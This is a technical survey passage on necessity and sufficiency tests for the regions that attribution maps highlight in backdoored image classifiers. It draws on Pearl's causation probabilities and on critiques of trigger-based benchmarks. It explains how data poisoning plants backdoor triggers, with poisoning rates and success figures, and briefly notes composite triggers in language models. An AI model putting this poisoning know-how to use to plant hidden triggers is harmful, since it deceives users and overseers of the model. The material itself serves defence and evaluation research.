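# Necessity and sufficiency tests for attributed trigger regions in backdoored models

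## Backdoors, triggers and attribution maps

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an output the attacker chose. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might recognise ordinary stop signs but label any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. A backdoor activation is an event in which a trigger causes the planted output.

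Someone who finds such an output will want to know which part of the input caused it. Attribution methods identify a candidate by scoring each pixel of an image, or each token (a word or part of a word) of a text, on its estimated contribution to the output. The full set of scores is an attribution map, usually shown as a heat map laid over the image.

If the hottest area of an attribution map is a small square in a corner, the square may have activated the backdoor. This is a causal claim, and two tests can check it. A necessity test removes the square's content to see whether the planted output stops. A sufficiency test puts that content into an input that the model was handling normally, to see whether the planted output appears. Both are harder to do well than they sound, partly because triggers differ so much and partly because the tester has to choose where the highlighted region ends.

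### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training set. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set out the standard method in *BadNets*, using a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added one or more bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed each copy's label to the one the backdoor was meant to produce. They then trained the network on the enlarged set without changing its architecture. The network learned to classify digits and also to associate bright pixels in that corner with the backdoor's label.

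The stamping step has a simple formula, which Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write as

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot \Delta$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde{x}$ is the stamped image, $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, and $M$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the image where $M$ is 1 and the image is unchanged where $M$ is 0. An experimenter who stamped the image has both $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ and so knows exactly which pixels changed, but a defender who finds a suspicious image while the model is in use normally has only $\tilde{x}$.

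The running example is a 32×32 colour image with a 3×3 white square stamped into its lower right corner. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same square to illustrate a BadNets trigger. The mask is 1 on 9 pixels and 0 on the other 1,015, so the trigger covers just under 0.9% of the image. Suppose that the model sorts images into ten equally common classes and that the attacker wants it to classify every stamped image as "aeroplane", the target class.

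The attack success rate measures how well this works. It is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, or, with $t$ for the target class and $y$ for the true one,

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big(f(\tilde{x}) = t \mid y \neq t\big)$$

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) includes the condition $y \neq t$ in its formula. A tenth of the images in the running example are already aeroplanes, so without this condition a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would show a "success rate" of 10%.

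Backdoor attacks can have very high success rates while barely reducing accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel to make a network mistake one digit for another, and tested all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The network failed to give the planted label on at most 0.09% of images with the pixel, and its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. A buyer who tested the model only on clean images would not notice the backdoor. The attack also worked on photographs. A traffic-sign detector trained with a yellow-square trigger labelled about 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. It also labelled a real stop sign as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence, after the researchers stuck a Post-it note on it.

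The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs varies widely. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports above 90% success on a face-recognition model with around 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of backdoored vision transformers (image models that process a picture as a sequence of small tiles), and some of those with 1% poisoned data reached only about 40–70% success. If a backdoor works half the time, half the stamped images never activate it, and deleting the trigger from those images cannot show whether it was necessary. A necessity test should therefore start from inputs on which the model gave the planted output, as Lin and colleagues' experiments do.

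### Patch, blended and input-specific triggers

The white square is a patch trigger, which means that the mask is 1 inside a definite area and 0 outside it. A patch can have other shapes, and it can be a physical object. Chen and colleagues used pictures of glasses as triggers, so that a person could activate the backdoor by putting the glasses on. Every patch has an outline, so one can check whether an attribution map highlights the area inside it.

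A blended trigger mixes a pattern into the image at partial strength. In Chen and colleagues' version the pattern, for instance a Hello Kitty cartoon, covers the whole picture:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\cdot k + (1-\alpha)\cdot x$$

where $k$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ its strength. This is the stamping formula with $M$ equal to $\alpha$ everywhere. In a 32×32 image the trigger would then occupy all 1,024 pixels, and "which region did it?" has no useful answer in terms of what the attacker changed. A newer attack, *Checkerboard* (2026), likewise spreads a dense, very faint pattern over the entire image. Faintness and extent are separate choices, though. As a baseline, Li and colleagues blended a 20×20 square into the corner of a 224×224 image, and that trigger still has edges, even if a person would struggle to see them.

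The trigger's strength can also change between training and use. Chen and colleagues trained a model on faces with the glasses blended in at $\alpha = 0.2$, then activated the backdoor with the same glasses at full strength. With 57 poisoned samples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The planted trigger, which is the pattern on the poisoned training examples, can therefore differ from the pattern in the input under investigation.

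Input-specific triggers differ from one image to the next. Li and colleagues define an attack as sample-specific if no two different images receive the same trigger. Their attack uses an encoder network to hide a short string in each image as invisible noise that depends on the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, go further and train for non-reusability, which means that a trigger generated for one image should not work on another. Pasting such a trigger into a new image may do nothing, even though it activated the backdoor in the original image.

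Li and colleagues point out that defences based on attribution maps need a trigger that is compact enough to show up on a map and that recurs across images, so that the defender can recognise it. Karayalçin and colleagues found that the early layers of vision transformers represent the blended Hello Kitty trigger by different features in different tiles, because each tile contains a different piece of the cartoon. Researchers who use triggers as ground truth for attribution methods tend to favour patch triggers, because only these have a clear boundary to compare with the highlighted region.

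### How attribution methods score pixels

A gradient map measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the version that needs only one backward pass through the network. Each pixel's score is the derivative $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$ (often its absolute value), where $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The method's weakness is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and $x$ gets no attribution even though it caused the rise. A trigger that drives the target class's score to its ceiling could plausibly get no attribution for the same reason.

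Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the actual image:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores of all pixels sum to the difference between the model's output on the image and on the baseline, a property called completeness. The choice of baseline matters because the integral for each pixel is multiplied by that pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, a white square differs from it as much as possible and is likely to score high. A black square would score exactly zero, however strongly it activated the backdoor.

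Grad-CAM works on the network's internal grid instead of on pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image some learned feature is present. They average the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and combine the maps:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

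The result is coarse. For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, it is a 14×14 grid that software stretches to the size of the image. If a network shrinks the running example to an 8×8 grid, each cell covers 16 pixels, and even a map that highlights only the correct cell marks an area nearly twice the size of the trigger.

Occlusion and LIME need no access to the model's internals. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a grey square over the image and records how the output changes at each position. A large drop in the class score means the covered area mattered. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), first cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then greys out many random subsets of them, runs the model on each variant, and fits a linear model that predicts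 the output from which superpixels remain, with more weight on variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the superpixels' scores. These scores depend on how the image is cut, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) studies this dependence. If the segmentation merges the white square with a pale patch of sky next to it, LIME can only score the two together.

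Both methods also feed the model images with grey holes in them. These images are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, so the output may change because the hole itself is unfamiliar rather than because of what it hides. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern in 2017 about experiments that alter the top-scoring pixels and measure the drop in class score, and it applies equally to necessity tests.

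### From a map to a region

These methods output attribution maps rather than regions. Getting an attributed region requires applying a cutoff to the map, and there are three common ways to do this.

One can keep every pixel above a fixed fraction of the map's maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% and drew a box around the largest connected piece. It is unclear which fraction is right. In *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), which deals with radar images, a threshold of 45% gave a box that fitted the object. On the same map, 30% included too much background, and values above 45% covered only part of the object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) found that the best threshold varies widely between datasets and network architectures. Its extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*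 (2020), warns that one method can seem to beat another at a fixed threshold without producing better maps.

Yang and colleagues keep the top $k$ per cent of pixels, which avoids some of this because every map then yields a region of equal size. But $k$ has to be chosen, and the ideal value for the running example, 0.9%, is available only to someone who already knows how big the trigger is. At 5% the region has 51 pixels, at least 42 of which lie outside the square.

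Lin and colleagues instead ran an edge detector over the map and drew the smallest rectangle containing all the detected edges. This works well when the map has one compact hot spot. But if the detector picks up a second hot spot in the opposite corner, even a weak one, the rectangle can stretch over most of the image.

Yang and colleagues found that maps that keep negative scores highlight clearly different areas from maps that use absolute values. Gradient maps located triggers better with absolute values, whereas Grad-CAM hardly changed.

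The standard measure of fit between an attributed region $R$ and the trigger's area $T$ is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|R \cup T|}$$

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For the nine-pixel square it behaves as follows.

| Attributed region | Pixels in region | Trigger pixels covered | IoU |
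|---|---|---|---|
| The exact 3×3 square | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| One 4×4 grid cell in the corner | 16 | 9 | 0.56 |
| A 2×2 square inside the trigger | 4 | 4 | 0.44 |
| A 5×5 square in the corner | 25 | 9 | 0.36 |
| A 3×3 square, one pixel too far in on both axes | 9 | 4 | 0.29 |
| The top 5% of pixels, trigger included | 51 | 9 | 0.18 |
| The whole image | 1,024 | 9 | 0.01 |

The 2×2 square misses more than half of the trigger but has a higher IoU than the 5×5 square, which contains all of it. That ranking is fair if the backdoor needs only those four pixels, but if it needs any of the other five, the 2×2 square alone would not activate it, and its IoU would still be 0.44. Lin and colleagues found low overlap with a strong effect on one ResNet-50 classifier with a 20×20 trigger in the corner. The boxes from Grad-CAM had an average IoU of just 0.16, yet restoring the clean pixels inside them returned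 every test image to its true label. Overlap with the trigger shows where the map points, but testing whether the pixels there caused the output requires changing them.

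## What it means for a region to be necessary or sufficient

Each test runs the model on two versions of an image and compares the outputs. Take a backdoored model $f$ with target class $t$, a triggered image $\tilde{x}$ that $f$ assigns to $t$, and a region $R$, which can be any set of pixels. Let $\tilde{x}[R\leftarrow u]$ be the same image after a fill $u$ has taken the place of whatever was in $R$. The fill might be plain grey, noise, or the clean pixels from before the stamping. The necessity of $R$ is the probability that the planted output stops:

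$$N(R) = \Pr\big(f(\tilde{x}[R\leftarrow u]) \neq t \;\mid\; f(\tilde{x}) = t\big)$$

For sufficiency, the tester needs a host image $h$ that $f$ does not assign to $t$, and copies the content of $R$ into it:

$$S(R) = \Pr\big(f(h[R\leftarrow \tilde{x}]) = t \;\mid\; f(h) \neq t\big)$$

The host might be the clean counterpart (the same image before it received the trigger), a blank canvas or an unrelated photograph. The tester computes the probabilities over whatever the test varies, which may be the images, the fills or the hosts. A score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the fill or hosts used.

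### Pearl's probabilities of causation

These two scores are close relatives of quantities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out for law and medicine. Let $x$ mean that the suspected cause happened and $x'$ that it did not, and let $y$ and $y'$ mean the same for the effect. A subscript marks a hypothetical, so $y_x$ means that the effect would happen if someone made the cause happen. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, defines a probability of necessity, a probability of sufficiency, and a probability of both together:

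$$\text{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad \text{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad \text{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

PN is the probability that, in a case where both cause and effect occurred, the effect would have been absent without the cause. PS is the probability that, in a case where neither occurred, introducing the cause would have produced the effect. PNS is the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and be absent without it. For a backdoor, $x$ means that $R$ holds its original content, and $y$ means that the model outputs $t$. $N(R)$ is then PN, with the fill standing in for the absence of the cause, and $S(R)$ is PS.

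PN and PS can differ greatly. One of Pearl's examples compares leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah with high and low exposure to fallout from nuclear tests. There were 30 deaths among about 69,000 children with high exposure and 16 among about 59,000 with low exposure. Assume that radiation never prevents leukaemia and that the two groups are otherwise comparable. Then the probability that a child who died of leukaemia after high exposure would not have died of it with low exposure (PN) is about 37.5%. The probability that a child who had low exposure and did not die of leukaemia would have died of it with high exposure (PS) is about 1.6 in 10,000.

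Pearl needed those assumptions because nobody can observe the same child both exposed and unexposed. Testing a neural network is much easier because the tester can run it on both versions of the same image and count how often the output changes. Suppose a tester stamps the white square from the running example onto 1,000 images of things other than aeroplanes. The model labelled 30 of them as aeroplanes before the stamping, and it labels 930 as aeroplanes afterwards, including the original 30. The square changed the output on 900 of the 1,000 images, so PNS is 0.90. Restoring the clean pixels would remove the aeroplane label from 900 of the 930 images that have it after stamping, so $N = 0.97$. Stamping added the label to 900 of the 970 images that didn't already have it, so $S = 0.93$.

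PNS here is 0.90, the difference between the two rates, 93% and 3%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that PNS equals this difference whenever adding the cause never prevents the effect, which they call monotonicity. Without monotonicity, the difference is only a lower bound. If the square had turned 910 images into aeroplanes and also caused the model to stop classifying 10 of the original 30 as aeroplanes, the rates would still be 93% and 3%, but PNS would be 0.91. Detecting this requires comparing each image with its own clean counterpart, because the overall rates are the same in both cases.

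### Versions adapted to explaining models

Several groups have adapted necessity and sufficiency to explanations of a model's output. They include Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024). The words are the same but the formulas are not. In the notation of this section they are:

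| Source | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | $P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$ |
| Watson and colleagues | $P(f(z)=t \mid c(z)=1)$ | $P(c(z)=1 \mid f(z)=t)$ |
| Mothilal and colleagues | $P(y=t \mid x_R\leftarrow a)$ | $P\big((x_R\leftarrow a' \Rightarrow y\neq t) \mid x_R=a,\ x_{-R}=b,\ y=t\big)$ |
| *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* | $\rho\big(f(x), f_R(x)\big)\le\epsilon$ | $\rho\big(f_{R^c}(x), f_\emptyset(x)\big)\le\epsilon$ |

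In Watson and colleagues' formulas, $c$ is any yes-or-no property of an input $z$, such as "contains the white square". They compare their sufficiency to a classifier's precision and their necessity to its recall. Their necessity is the share of all "aeroplane" outputs that come from images with the square, so it depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images carry the square, that all 100 activate the backdoor, and that the model correctly recognises 90 real aeroplanes among the rest. Necessity is then 100 out of 190, or 0.53. With 500 stamped images and 50 real aeroplanes it rises to 0.91, although the model is the same. Pearl's PN, which is what a necessity test on a backdoor measures, is 1 in both pools if removing the square always stops the planted output. Watson and colleagues show that Pearl's necessity corresponds, in their framework, to the sufficiency of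 the square's *absence* for a different output.

Mothilal and colleagues fix one input and vary the replacement value $a'$, so their necessity measure is close to $N(R)$ for one image and many fills. Their sufficiency measure sets the content of $R$ to $a$ and varies everything else, but it also counts inputs whose output was already $t$. Irrelevant content can therefore score above zero, as it would under an attack success rate that counted real aeroplanes. With the running example's ten equally common classes and a perfectly accurate model, a pasted picture of a lamp post would score 0.10 on their measure and 0 on Pearl's.

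*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* uses the model's score instead of its label. In its formulas, $f_R(x)$ is the average score when the pixels in $R$ stay and random reference values fill the rest, $R^c$ is everything outside $R$, $f_\emptyset$ is the average score when nothing stays, and $\rho$ is a distance. Removing a necessary region must bring the score down to the uninformed baseline, $f_\emptyset$. Suppose that removing a region lowers the "aeroplane" score from 0.99 to 0.45, and "bird" now has the highest score, 0.50. The region passes a necessity test on labels because the model no longer outputs the planted label. But if the baseline is 0.10, the "aeroplane" score is still 0.35 above it, so much of the evidence for "aeroplane" must lie outside the region.

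"Necessary" and "sufficient" can swap meanings depending on what a paper treats as the cause. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) treats altering a feature as the cause and a change in the prediction as the effect. If altering a region is sufficient to change the output, then the region's content was necessary for that output, so the paper's "sufficiency" is roughly what a backdoor tester would call necessity.

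### A backdoor with two pieces

Suppose the trigger has two pieces, a white square $A$ in the lower right corner and a white square $B$ in the lower left. The attacker has stamped both on a photograph of a ship and a buoy. Clean photographs contain neither square. The backdoor could follow an AND rule, under which the model outputs "aeroplane" only if both squares are present, or an OR rule, under which either square is enough.

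Under the AND rule, deleting $A$ from the photograph leaves only $B$, and the planted output stops. Pasting $A$ into a clean photograph does nothing, because $B$ is missing. So $A$ is necessary but not sufficient. Under the OR rule, deleting $A$ changes nothing, because $B$ keeps the backdoor active, while pasting $A$ into a clean photograph activates it at once. So $A$ is sufficient but not necessary. Filling in the other cases the same way gives this table, assuming a fill that has no effect of its own:

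| Region | AND: necessity | AND: sufficiency | OR: necessity | OR: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$, $B$ and the surrounding sea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The buoy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who ran only the necessity test under the OR rule, or only the sufficiency test under the AND rule, would find $A$ as irrelevant as the buoy.

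Pearl illustrates redundancy, the OR case, with a firing squad of two perfect marksmen who both shoot on the captain's order. Either shot is certain to kill (PS = 1), but without it the prisoner would still have died from the other (PN = 0). For conjunction, the AND case, Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, uses a fire that needs both a match and oxygen. Striking a match has a high probability of sufficiency because oxygen is nearly always present, while adding oxygen has a low one because lit matches are rare. The sufficiency of one component depends on how often the other is already present. If 30% of the host photographs had a bright lower left corner that the model treated as $B$, then $A$ would score 0.3 under the AND rule instead of 0. Pearl also notes that if the two components always occur together, each has a sufficiency of zero, because whenever one is absent, the other is too.

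A genuine cause can fail both tests. Suppose that the trigger has three squares and any two of them activate the backdoor. Deleting one from an image with all three leaves two, so the backdoor still activates. Pasting one into a clean image does nothing. Each square therefore scores 0 on both tests, as the buoy does. Mothilal and colleagues draw on the philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern's idea of an *actual cause*. A feature counts as an actual cause if changing it changes the output under some setting of the other features, even if not under the present one. In practice, the tester deletes one square first and then tests the other two. Each is now necessary, whereas no such deletion makes the buoy necessary. However, the number of combinations to test doubles with every extra piece.

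Real backdoors often fall between these rules. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested a trigger made of four short bars near the top left corner of the image. They used federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending in updates computed on their own data. They measured the attack success rate for all 15 combinations of bars. They classed a model as needing the whole trigger if the four bars together worked on at least 80% of images and no smaller combination worked on more than 20%. If a single bar reached 80%, they classed the bars as independently effective.

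None of their models needed the whole trigger. When the attackers trained on all four bars together, the backdoor reached 80% success in 57 of 60 models, and all 57 fell between the two classes. In the typical model, the best single bar had 0.19 times the success rate of the full trigger. When each attacker trained on just one bar, the backdoor reached 80% in 43 of 60 models, 19 of those 43 had a bar that was effective on its own, and the typical ratio rose to 0.86. So the way the attacker trains the model moves it towards AND or OR but doesn't guarantee either. A tester who deletes or inserts part of a trigger can expect scores between 0 and 1.

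In language models, attackers sometimes choose the rule. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes multi-trigger attacks, in which any one of several triggers is enough, and composite attacks, which need several keys to all be present in different parts of the prompt. With a composite attack, a tester who pastes one suspicious phrase into a clean prompt will see nothing unusual.

### Why the size of the region matters

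In the table, adding the sea to $A$ and $B$ did not worsen the test results. If we keep adding pixels, the region eventually becomes the whole image, which passes both tests trivially. Replacing every pixel with its clean counterpart removes the trigger, and copying every pixel into a host recreates the triggered image. The whole image would pass for any trigger in any image, so its passing does not help locate the cause.

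The usual remedy is a minimality condition. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model's label when the rest of the image is masked. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it has the same effect. A necessary explanation is a minimal set that changes the label when masked, and a complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adopts the same idea of sufficiency, on the grounds that an explanation should contain no redundant pixels.

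A minimal region is not always unique. Under the OR rule, $A$ and $B$ are each a minimal sufficient region, and the smallest necessary region contains both. Under the AND rule, each square alone is a minimal necessary region, and only the pair is sufficient. Under either rule, the pair is the smallest region that passes both tests, which is a good reason to run both tests and to test combinations as well as single pieces.

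Before testing for sufficiency, the model should also be run on the blank background alone. Kelly and Chockler point out that if the model gives a completely masked image the same label as the original, the minimal sufficient region is the empty set. For example, if a backdoored model classified a plain grey square as an aeroplane, any small region on a grey background could look sufficient for that label.

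A tester who looks only at labels can shrink a region too far. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, the network ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels kept that label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, which was still higher than for any other class. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define explanations that must reach a chosen confidence. Watson and colleagues instead set a threshold $\tau$ on the probability of sufficiency. A candidate qualifies if it reaches $\tau$ and no preferable candidate, such as a smaller one, does so. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* fixes a maximum size and looks for the region that does best within that limit.

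Finding a minimal region by brute force is impractical. A 32×32 image has $2^{1024}$ possible regions, and Watson and colleagues say that their exhaustive method cannot handle images without a lot of preprocessing. Shrinking the attributed region bit by bit until it stops passing is unreliable, because in real networks a larger region can do worse than a smaller one inside it. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that ResNet-50 classified as a ladybird, as it did the whole photograph. Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. In the washbasin example, a region that was both sufficient and necessary gave a confidence of 0.76, and adding more pixels from the photograph lowered it to the original 0.6.

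The same could happen with a trigger. Copying a large patch of sea into a clean photograph along with $A$ and $B$ adds evidence for "ship", which may compete with the planted output. Deleting a larger region may not score better either, since what remains might look like an aeroplane for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

For this reason, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* defines a stricter property, calling a region *super-sufficient* if it and every larger region containing it are sufficient. If the original score and the baseline are well apart, a super-sufficient region $P$ must share some pixels with any necessary region $Q$. Otherwise, the pixels outside $Q$ would include all of $P$, so keeping only those pixels would have to leave the score close to the original. But because $Q$ is necessary, keeping only those pixels would also have to bring the score close to the baseline.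 A tester who finds a sufficient region and a necessary one with no overlap can therefore conclude that some larger region containing the sufficient one is not sufficient.

### One image or many

For a single image, a fixed fill and a deterministic model, necessity is either 0 or 1. Fractions come from averaging over images or fills, and the same average can describe different situations. A necessity of 0.5 might mean that the region was necessary in half of the images. It might also mean that in every image half of the fills stopped the activation, which would be more reason to doubt the fills than the region.

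Averages can also hide a cause completely. In Pearl's example of a bet on a fair coin, people win half the time whether they bet on heads or tails, so the choice has no effect on average. Yet everyone who won would have lost by betting the other way. Likewise, if a stamped square moved 100 images into the target class and 100 others out of it, the share of images classified as the target would not change, although the square caused the output for each of the first 100.

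The kind of claim that matters depends on the purpose. An analyst investigating one suspicious misclassification wants to know whether the region was necessary in that image. A defender who plans to block every image containing the pattern needs to know how reliably it activates the backdoor in other images, which requires a sufficiency test on many hosts. Pearl similarly associates necessary causation with a specific event and sufficient causation with the general tendency of one type of event to produce another. For example, a trigger that works on only 5% of images may still be fully responsible for an activation in one of them.

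### The region and the map are separate claims

A region can pass both tests even if the attribution map does not reflect how the model reached its output. In the running example, a map that highlights the lower right corner of every image, whatever the model does, would always highlight the white square, and the square would pass both tests. The tests would confirm the claim about the region, but the map would contain no information about the model. Testing the map would require moving the trigger, or retraining the model without the backdoor, and checking whether the highlighted area changed accordingly.

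Conversely, an accurate map might highlight $A$ under the OR rule, since $A$ can activate the backdoor, but $A$ would then fail the necessity test. Occlusion covers one small area at a time, so it amounts to a series of necessity tests. Under the OR rule, covering either square leaves the other in place, and if the model's score for "aeroplane" is already at its maximum, the occlusion map may be blank at both.

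Mothilal and colleagues compared attribution scores with necessity and sufficiency on three income and credit datasets. They used LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, to rank the features behind each prediction. Then they tried to change the prediction by altering only one of the top three features, which tests necessity, or by altering everything except that feature, which tests sufficiency. On the German-Credit dataset, altering a single top feature changed the prediction less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Altering the features outside the top three almost always changed it. On two of the datasets, holding a top feature fixed hardly ever prevented a change, so its measured sufficiency was close to zero.

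Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because the search could alter 17 of German-Credit's 20 features at once in one case and only one in the other. Credit data also spreads its evidence over many features, whereas a patch trigger concentrates it in a few pixels, so attributed regions may well do better on backdoors. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, so the rankings carried some information, but a high rank did not guarantee necessity or sufficiency.

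### False passes and false fails

These tests can give a false pass, which makes a region look like the cause when it is not, or a false fail, which makes a region look irrelevant when it is the cause. Recognizing either error requires knowing the effective region, which is the part of the input that actually activates the backdoor. This region is known by construction in the two-square example but usually unknown in a trained network, where even the pattern the attacker stamped may not match it exactly.

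Some errors come from reading too much into a correct measurement. Under the OR rule, square $A$'s necessity score of 0 is accurate, and it becomes a false fail only if the tester concludes that $A$ played no part. The same is true of the sufficiency score of 0 under the AND rule, and of both scores in the three-square example. Testing combinations of pieces can correct these errors. A score of 1 for the whole image is also accurate, but it becomes a false pass if the tester treats it as evidence of where the trigger is.

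The intervention can also give a wrong result. If a tester covers the white square with a white fill, the trigger stays intact and the activation continues, which is a false fail for the square. A grey patch over the buoy might disrupt the model enough that it stops outputting "aeroplane", which would be a false pass for the buoy. A simple check is to put the same patch in several other places. If the patch stops the activation everywhere, then stopping it in the lower right corner is no evidence that the trigger was there.

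## Whether the planted trigger is the region the model uses

Researchers who grade attribution methods on backdoored models usually treat the planted trigger as the right answer. Lin and colleagues reason that the trigger is the most important feature behind the misclassification, so a good attribution map should highlight it. By this reasoning, a map should get a perfect score only if it highlights the whole trigger and nothing else, which is what IoU measures.

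This assumes that the model uses all of the stamped pattern, which training does not guarantee. Training adjusts the network until it gives the planted label to stamped images. If three of the nine white pixels are enough to tell stamped images from clean ones, the network may never learn to use the other six. If the model in the running example responds only to the right-hand column of the square, a map that highlights exactly those three pixels has an IoU of 0.33, while a map that highlights the full square has an IoU of 1.00, even though two-thirds of the pixels it marks have no effect on the output.

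Yang and colleagues criticize Lin and colleagues' benchmark for not guaranteeing that the trigger alone changes the prediction. In their own benchmark, they train models until the backdoor works on up to 100% of stamped images, and they blend the trigger with the image beneath it so that it appears against varied content. This is good evidence that the stamped area contains a cause of the changed prediction, but a model that used only a third of the trigger could also reach 100%. One of their scores, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the attributed region covers. It too would be 0.33 for the correct three-pixel map.

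Using triggers as ground truth also assumes that no other pattern activates the backdoor. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this assumption and uses the term "trigger generalization" for cases where other patterns also activate the backdoor.

### Corrections to the scoring

Ya and colleagues first repeated Lin and colleagues' procedure on two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). One of their CIFAR-10 models matches the running example. They also used a compass-like pattern, and put each pattern either in the corner or at random positions. They scored seven attribution methods on 100 test images.

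Ya and colleagues found three flaws in the scoring. First, the original procedure took absolute values of gradients for some methods but not others, so the maps were not comparable. They took absolute values for every method. Second, the original procedure cut every map at a fixed threshold, which affects each image differently. They judged that this flaw mattered most, and instead kept as many top-scoring pixels as the trigger contains. Third, the original procedure computed IoU on a rectangle drawn around the selected pixels, while they computed it on the pixels themselves.

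The table gives each method's average rank by IoU, where 1 is best, with CIFAR-10 before the slash and GTSRB after it. Guided backpropagation is a gradient map that keeps only positive signals, guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map, and feature ablation removes groups of pixels and records the change in output. The last column uses trigger patterns found by a search algorithm, as described below.

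| Method | Original scoring | Corrected scoring | Corrected, synthesized triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 5.25 / 2.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.67 / 4.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 / 3.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.67 / 4.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 / 6.50 | 7.00 / 7.00 | 6.00 / 7.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 / 3.75 | 4.50 / 5.00 | 5.67 / 6.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 / 2.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 1.67 |
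| Feature ablation | 2.50 / 2.25 | 3.00 / 2.75 | 2.00 / 1.33 |
| LIME | 6.25 / 6.50 | 1.00 / 1.25 | 2.00 / 3.00 |

Changing how the experimenters turned attribution maps into regions moved LIME from joint last to first. Its IoU for the white square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.002 to 0.979, and its new average over the four planted triggers on that dataset was 0.98.

Some of the corrected scores are also odd. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation are different methods, but their IoUs match to three decimals on every planted trigger, so the code may have run the same method twice. Grad-CAM scores almost exactly zero. One likely reason is that its grid is coarse, so the nine hottest pixels can all miss the square even when the map highlights the right cell. A defender would not know the trigger size, but the ranks hardly changed when Ya and colleagues replaced it with a cutoff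 computed separately for each map.

### Patterns that nobody planted

To look for other triggers, Ya and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs possible triggers by optimization. It starts from a random mask $M'$ and pattern $\Delta'$, stamps them on clean images to get $\hat{x}$, and adjusts both to minimize

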